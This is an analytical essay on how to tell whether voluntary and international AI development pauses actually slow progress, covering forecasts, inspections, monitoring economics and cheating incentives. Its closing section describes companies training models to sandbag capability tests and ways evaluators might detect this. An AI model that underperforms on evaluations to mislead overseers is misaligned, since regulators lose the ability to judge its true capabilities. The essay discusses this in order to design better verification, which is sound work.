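Scientists can model the effect of a restraint much better when they understand the process it interrupts. In 2009 a team led by the NASA scientist Paul Newman simulated the atmosphere without the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy ozone. In their "world avoided", two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065, and sunlight in a city such as Washington could burn skin in about five minutes.

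The chemistry behind this was well established. Sunlight breaks up chlorofluorocarbons high in the atmosphere and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom removes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, transfers it to another oxygen atom, and can then destroy more ozone. Scientists had measured these reactions in laboratories, and they could check the simulation's results for past years against decades of ozone measurements.

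They could not measure how much of these chemicals people would have produced without the treaty. Newman's team assumed growth of 3% a year, which multiplies annual production by ten from 1987 to 2065. Growth of 1% would only about double it. Downs and colleagues, who argued that producers were already willing to cut back, would presumably choose a lower rate. The chemistry shows what a given amount of chlorine does to the ozone layer, but even in this unusually good case, the estimate of how much the treaty achieved depends on a guess about behaviour.

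For AI, companies' behaviour is just as uncertain, and there is no equivalent of the ozone chemistry. Nobody has measured how research speeds up once AI does most of it, because that has never happened. The AI Futures Project has to estimate the speed-up from the same few years of data it uses to predict what companies will do. It can't test the result against a past case, as Newman's team could with the ozone hole.

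### Has the field slowed since September?

In September 2026 Amodei, Altman and Musk all said that AI development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei and Altman also promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. But ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected a coordinated slowdown.

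Altman said he expected progress to remain rapid, but that it "should be slower than it otherwise could be". This promise compares actual progress with what would have happened otherwise, so it would be hard to tell if it were broken. AI could improve faster every month, and he could still truthfully say that it would have improved even faster without the precautions.

Release dates can't yet show whether the field has slowed. Companies had probably done much of the work on this autumn's models before September, so a slowdown in training that began then might not show up in releases until 2027. Anthropic's pause in general releases also means fewer new models come out, even if the research behind them is going just as fast.

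Larsen and colleagues cite evidence closer to training itself, a graph Pachocki published of how well OpenAI's pretrained models predict text. They say it shows "remarkable acceleration" over roughly the past year. But most of that year came before the September statements, so the graph is better evidence of the trend that the pledges were meant to change than of whether they have changed it.

Even clear evidence that AI progress has accelerated since September would show little about what the pauses did. Suppose a company's models are improving twice as fast as a year ago, but would be improving 2.2 times as fast without its pauses and other precautions. Those measures have slowed its progress by 9%, but anyone measuring that progress would still find that its speed had doubled.

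The pauses were too short to produce a visible slowdown. OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days, and the first stopped only some of the company's training. If the effective delay was a tenth of that, it would be two or three days, which no one could detect in a trend where releases routinely slip by weeks.

### Safety or strategy

Critics suspect that the pauses and pledges serve mainly to make the AI companies look responsible. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists early complaints about the July statement, including virtue signalling and regulatory capture, which means getting rules written that favour the companies they regulate. Critics also noticed that the industry was asking the government to stop work that the companies could stop on their own. Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026) jokingly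 makes the same point about Altman. Landymore had reason to, since OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on superintelligence but also says that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

The timing gives the critics some support. When OpenAI and Anthropic announced their summer pauses, both were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic announced its pretraining delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading, and that they rose on the news. The rise suggests that investors did not expect the delay to cost the company much. But they may also have thought that a theft of its model or a serious accident would cost far more than a six-week delay, in which case the delay could be both sincere and profitable.

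Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts only part of this. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he says that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances leave it no choice. He also thinks that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence, and that this encourages others to race too.

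Some of the measures involve sacrifices, which makes it less likely that they are only meant to improve a company's image. Moving more than 100 skilled people off the work that makes models better is a real sacrifice in a close race. OpenAI also said that it would not go public this year while it continued its safety efforts, although a company can have other reasons to postpone a share sale. These sacrifices don't show that the measures will delay anything dangerous.

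The motive for a pause matters less for measuring its effect than the argument suggests. A cynical pause could delay a dangerous model for longer than a sincere one. Motives are more useful for predicting what a company will do next. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, defends Anthropic's refusal to stop unilaterally. In his example, stopping is a bad bet if Anthropic's leaders think there is about an 80% chance that things go well if they build powerful AI quickly, but only 60% if a rival does. His argument is sound if the percentages are right, though every company in the race could believe the same about itself. It also implies that a company will choose pauses that let it keep its place in the race, so voluntary pauses will tend to be shallow for the same reason that Downs and colleagues expected unenforced treaties to be.

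## How to set up an AI pause so that its effect can be measured

An AI pause could produce much better evidence than the cloning bans did if the people who set it up decide beforehand what to measure. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by AI company employees, says that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". Those tools include a way to tell whether a pause has worked.

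### Why an absence would tell us more

Companies clearly want more capable AI, whereas the main doubt about cloning was whether anyone able to do it wanted to. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion in its November share sale. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a path to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The next step is often feasible too, since leading companies release better models every few months.

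Suppose that without a pause, somebody would train a clearly better model every three months on average. The chance of six months passing without one would then be about 14%. If an effective pause raises that chance to 95%, six months without a clearly better model would give a likelihood ratio of about 7 in favor of the pause having worked. Eight years without a cloned child gave a ratio of only 1.35 in the middle estimate.

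In other ways, an AI pause is harder to judge than a ban on human cloning. AI capability is a matter of degree, whereas a child is either a clone or not. Research on algorithms also leaves few traces. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect intelligence agencies to notice a secret project with many researchers and chips. But a few researchers with ordinary computers could easily escape notice.

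### Choosing the target event

The same draft agreement defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that, so a pause needs an earlier target event that is easier to observe. This could be a training run above a certain size, a score on a capability test, or a milestone such as the "Automated Coder" in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. A company reaches that milestone when it would rather fire all its human software engineers than give up using AI.

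The definition also has to make clear whether it covers training, internal use or release, because the verdict on the 2023 letter depended on which of these was counted.

A limit on the size of training runs is precise, but it doesn't account for improvements in algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a company that obeyed the same limit for three years could end up with a model that would take 27 times as much computation to train with today's methods. For a pause at one company, the best target is probably a score on a broad index of capabilities, applied to the most capable model that anyone inside the company can use.

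### Recording the forecast first

Before the pause starts, forecasters can write down what they expect to happen without it. A written record helps because supporters of the pause will later tend to remember expecting rapid progress, while critics will tend to remember expecting little. A useful forecast includes a number, an error band, and the size of gain that would count as a failure of the pause.

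Outside forecasters who have seen the company's records would be a better choice than its own staff to make the forecast. The staff know the company's plans best, but they have a reason to forecast too high, because a high forecast makes the pause look more effective. The outside forecasters should also forecast several earlier six-month periods, using only data from before each one, to show how large their errors usually are.

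Forecasts of distant milestones are too uncertain to measure a pause's effect. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), cites the AI Futures Project's forecasts of the time from the Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top human experts in every field. The median forecasts range from 9 to 18 months, but the 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years. The effect of a six-month pause would be undetectable with that much uncertainty. A forecast of an index score six months ahead should be much more precise because it extends a recent trend only slightly.

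### Inputs, and people who can see them

A pause may take months to affect finished models, but it should immediately change the resources used to develop them. A company could record how much computation it uses for training, experiments, safety research and serving customers, how many people work on each, and how many experiments it starts. These records should begin well before the pause to provide a baseline for comparison.

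Cutting the inputs to research doesn't slow it by the same proportion. Gan assumes that the speed of research rises with the square root of the computation spent on it. Under that assumption, a company that cuts research from 50% of its computation to 5% reduces the input by 90% but slows its research by about 68%. Nobody knows the true relationship very well, so evaluators also need to measure outputs.

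Outsiders can't see most of this information. Ortutay reports that Amodei wants the law to place evaluators with "employee-like access" inside AI companies. These evaluators could test unreleased models, read the computing logs and ask staff what they were working on. The AI Futures Project says that METR, an independent evaluator, has already had this kind of access at Anthropic.

### Comparison groups and spillover

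Companies that don't pause can show how fast the field was moving anyway. If a dozen companies agreed to pause, they could also start at different times, ideally in random order, so that the late starters serve as a comparison for the early ones. The summer pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic were staggered in a sense, but they started only about two weeks apart and similar incidents had prompted both.

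Spillover can spoil the comparison, because companies learn from each other. Gan models a follower that is six months behind a leader and makes most of its progress by adopting the leader's methods. When the leader stops, the follower has fewer and fewer new methods to adopt.

In the simplest version of Gan's model, the follower takes 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, and about 80% of the follower's progress initially comes from the leader. If the leader pauses for six months, the follower makes only about as much progress in that time as it used to make in 4.1 months. Someone who used the follower as the comparison would conclude that the leader had lost about 4.1 months of progress, when it had lost six.

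Spillover can also make a pause look more effective than it was. If researchers or customers leave the paused company for its rivals, the rivals speed up and the gap between the paused company and its rivals widens. Evaluators should therefore track who hires whom, and whether rivals are training on the paused company's models.

### When to review it

A pause needs a review date and written criteria for ending or extending it. It also needs a second review some months after work resumes, because part of the effect may disappear. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) argues that a company can catch up after a pause if its stock of chips kept growing during it.

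In Gan's equations, computing power doubles every six months, and it takes 18 months without a pause to get from the Automated Coder to AI that outperforms the top experts. Under these assumptions, a six-month pause at the start of that period would delay its end by only about 2.4 months. Reviewers on the last day of the pause would find six months of lost progress, but the company would later make up most of it.

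### A six-month pause with three possible results

Suppose a company will stop developing more capable models for six months. Its best internal model has been gaining two points a month on a capability index. Beforehand, forecasters record that without the pause the company's best score would rise another 12 points in that time, with a 90% chance of a rise between 8 and 16. They also agree not to count the pause as a demonstrated success if the score rises more than 8 points. These numbers are invented.

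The estimated effect is the forecast gain minus the actual gain, and it has the same error band as the forecast.

| Actual gain | Estimated effect | 90% range | In months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 9 points | 5 to 13 | 4.5 (2.5 to 6.5) |
| 9 points | 3 points | −1 to 7 | 1.5 (−0.5 to 3.5) |
| 14 points | −2 points | −6 to 2 | −1 (−3 to 1) |

A gain of 3 points would be strong evidence that something slowed the company down. Evaluators could then check the computing logs to see whether the pause was responsible. If the company stopped training when the pause began, it probably was. If training continued but a large run failed, the slowdown was due to the failed run.

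A comparison group could help if the paused company gained 9 points, which would be inconclusive on its own. Suppose the same forecasters also made predictions for several unpaused companies, which then gained 3 points more than predicted. The forecasters probably underestimated the whole field, so a better estimate of the paused company's gain without a pause is 15 points, not 12. The estimated effect of the pause then doubles from 3 points to 6. The error band should also shrink, because the comparison removes errors that all the companies share.

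If the company gained 14 points, the pause probably delayed its progress by no more than a month. The logs could again help determine whether the company broke its promise or kept it and advanced anyway through better algorithms. A broken promise calls for better enforcement, but if the company complied, the pause restricted the wrong thing.

Suppose the true effect is a delay of three days, about what Lifland estimated for Anthropic's late start on pretraining. That is 0.2 points on this index, and the forecast could be off by 4 points in either direction, so no result could show whether the pause had worked. Evaluators would have to average about 400 such pauses, with independent forecast errors, just to shrink the error band to the size of the effect. For a pause like this, they should say in advance that they can't measure the delay. They can still check whether the company finished the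 promised safeguards before it resumed.

### What inspectors would count

A pause between countries also has to deal with governments that lie. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would put the United States and China in charge of a worldwide halt. Its rules depend on how many arithmetic operations a training run uses.

| Size of training run | Rule |
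|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No report or approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Governments report the code, data and expected size in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

Further training of existing models has a lower limit, 10²³ operations.

Governments would have 120 days to bring every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Each government would submit a register of its clusters, listing their location, the type and number of chips, and serial numbers where available, and update it every 90 days.

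Inspectors could count a facility's chips, install cameras and measure its power use. Operators would have to declare what their chips had been computing, and inspectors could rerun some of those computations to see whether the results matched.

The chance of detection, d, would depend heavily on the size of the data centre. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find one with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. Inspectors who suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection, with access within 24 hours. But the United States and China would both have to agree to each inspection, so either could block one on its own territory.

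The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Inspectors would check compliance by interviewing researchers and tracking where they work, and countries would offer whistleblowers asylum. By the draft's estimate, the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, which makes monitoring them more practical. Checks on mid-sized training runs might also reveal that algorithms were still improving. But inspectors would allow only approved methods in those runs, so a secret project would have good reason not to use its discoveries there.

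Scher and colleagues say that many of their numbers are only guesses. Even with perfect numbers, the inspections would mainly show whether the agreement was being followed. Estimating its effectiveness would still require a forecast of what AI companies would have done without it.

### Why a long pause gets harder to police

In Gan's model, two rival countries stop improving their AI but keep adding chips. The follower is six months behind. If it secretly keeps improving its AI from the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it waits a year before cheating, it needs only 8.6 months because it has more computing power. The gap in capability hasn't changed, but the leader has less time to discover the cheating and respond.

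Suppose that monitoring would uncover a secret project at an average rate of m times a month. The chance of catching it within w months is then 1 − exp(−mw), which has the same form as the earlier formula for hidden events. To make cheating unattractive, the countries need at least

m = 0.383 ÷ w

where 0.383 reflects how tempting it is to cheat compared with cooperating. Each country gains 1.5 units from cooperating, and monitoring costs 27 units for each unit of m. They will therefore pay for an m of at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056.

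| Month of the pause | Time to catch up, in months | Monitoring needed | Will both countries pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

The cost of the necessary monitoring exceeds the gain from cooperation once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens at month 18.9.

That date depends almost entirely on assumptions. Gan chose the values of cooperation and cheating and the cost of monitoring for illustration, and says that no evidence guides some of them. The six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time are based on the AI Futures Project's judgments. Cooperation holds until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much, and never starts if it costs twice as much. If computing power doubles every three months instead of six, the date moves to month 10.9. An agreement that also commits both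 countries to the same safety research lasts until month 25.5.

The model also assumes that a country gains a decisive advantage by passing the level at which its rival froze. In Gan's own simulation of a 36-month pause, a cheating follower gets ahead for a while, but the leader still reaches the most advanced AI first. The size of a country's lead is also uncertain, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists how to measure it as an open research question.

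If chips accumulate during a pause, the time to respond shrinks. This general result is more believable than the date. Requiring inspectors to find violations within a year would be good enough at the start but useless later. Reviews should become more frequent as the pause goes on, or the countries should limit the number of new chips.

Proving compliance also takes much more monitoring than deterring cheating. At the start of Gan's pause, the cheapest monitoring that would deter cheating has only a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time. A year without a finding would be only about 1.5 times as likely if the follower had complied as if it had cheated all year. A 95% chance of catching cheating within the year would take an m of 0.25, more than four times what the countries would pay for.

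### Which limits are easiest to measure

People who want to slow AI down disagree about what to restrict, and some of their proposals would be much easier to evaluate than others.

| Restriction | What evaluators would check | What they would have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Full pause: all computation goes to serving customers | Whether any training is under way | Whether staff are preparing data or methods for later |
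| Minimum shares for customers and safety research, such as 70% and 25% | Computing logs | Whether "safety research" also makes models more capable |
| Waiting period before new models can help with AI research | The date when training ended | Which uses count as helping with AI research |
| Ceiling on risk, such as a 1% chance of catastrophe a month | Estimates by several outside assessors | Almost everything |

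The AI Futures Project thinks that a ceiling on risk would be best if regulators could run it well, because it targets the danger itself. Such a ceiling is also the hardest option to evaluate. A company that kept to a 1% monthly risk would have an 89% chance of getting through a year without a catastrophe, while one that secretly ran a 3% monthly risk would still have a 69% chance. A safe year would therefore be only weak evidence that a company had kept to the ceiling, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.3.

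A full pause should be the easiest to evaluate, because it is simple to check and should have the largest effect. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Ortutay. He would instead block models that reach certain capability levels unless safety has improved to match. That rule might block nothing for a year, either because companies had prepared well or because the safety standard was too low. To tell which, evaluators would need to know what safety work companies would have done without the rule.

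### Gaming the measurements

If a company's permission to resume work depends on a number, the company has a reason to manipulate that number. It could train a model to do badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. It could stockpile training data during a pause, or pay another firm to generate the data. It could also describe ordinary research as safety research.

The AI Futures Project has proposed answers to several of these problems. Evaluators can briefly train a model on the kind of task in the test, which should reveal hidden abilities. They can also use AI to search the company's records for signs of sandbagging, and keep some of their tests private. Companies that claim computation for safety research would have to publish the results and most of the code, so anything that made models more capable would also help their competitors. The group thinks these methods are likely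 to expose sandbagging, but nobody has tried them on a company with billions of dollars at stake.

Using several measures at once would help more than perfecting any one of them. A company can hold down a test score fairly easily, but it is much harder to also hide the computation, staff time and experiments behind a better model from people who work in the building. If the score stays flat but the logs show heavy training, evaluators know to investigate what was trained.

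The temptation to cheat is weakest before the measurements have consequences. The AI Futures Project suggests testing the verification methods before enforcing any limits, although it would prefer to try out the limits as well. A trial without limits would show how noisy the measurements are and how far off forecasts usually are. It would also provide the record of normal progress that evaluators of the 2026 pauses lacked.
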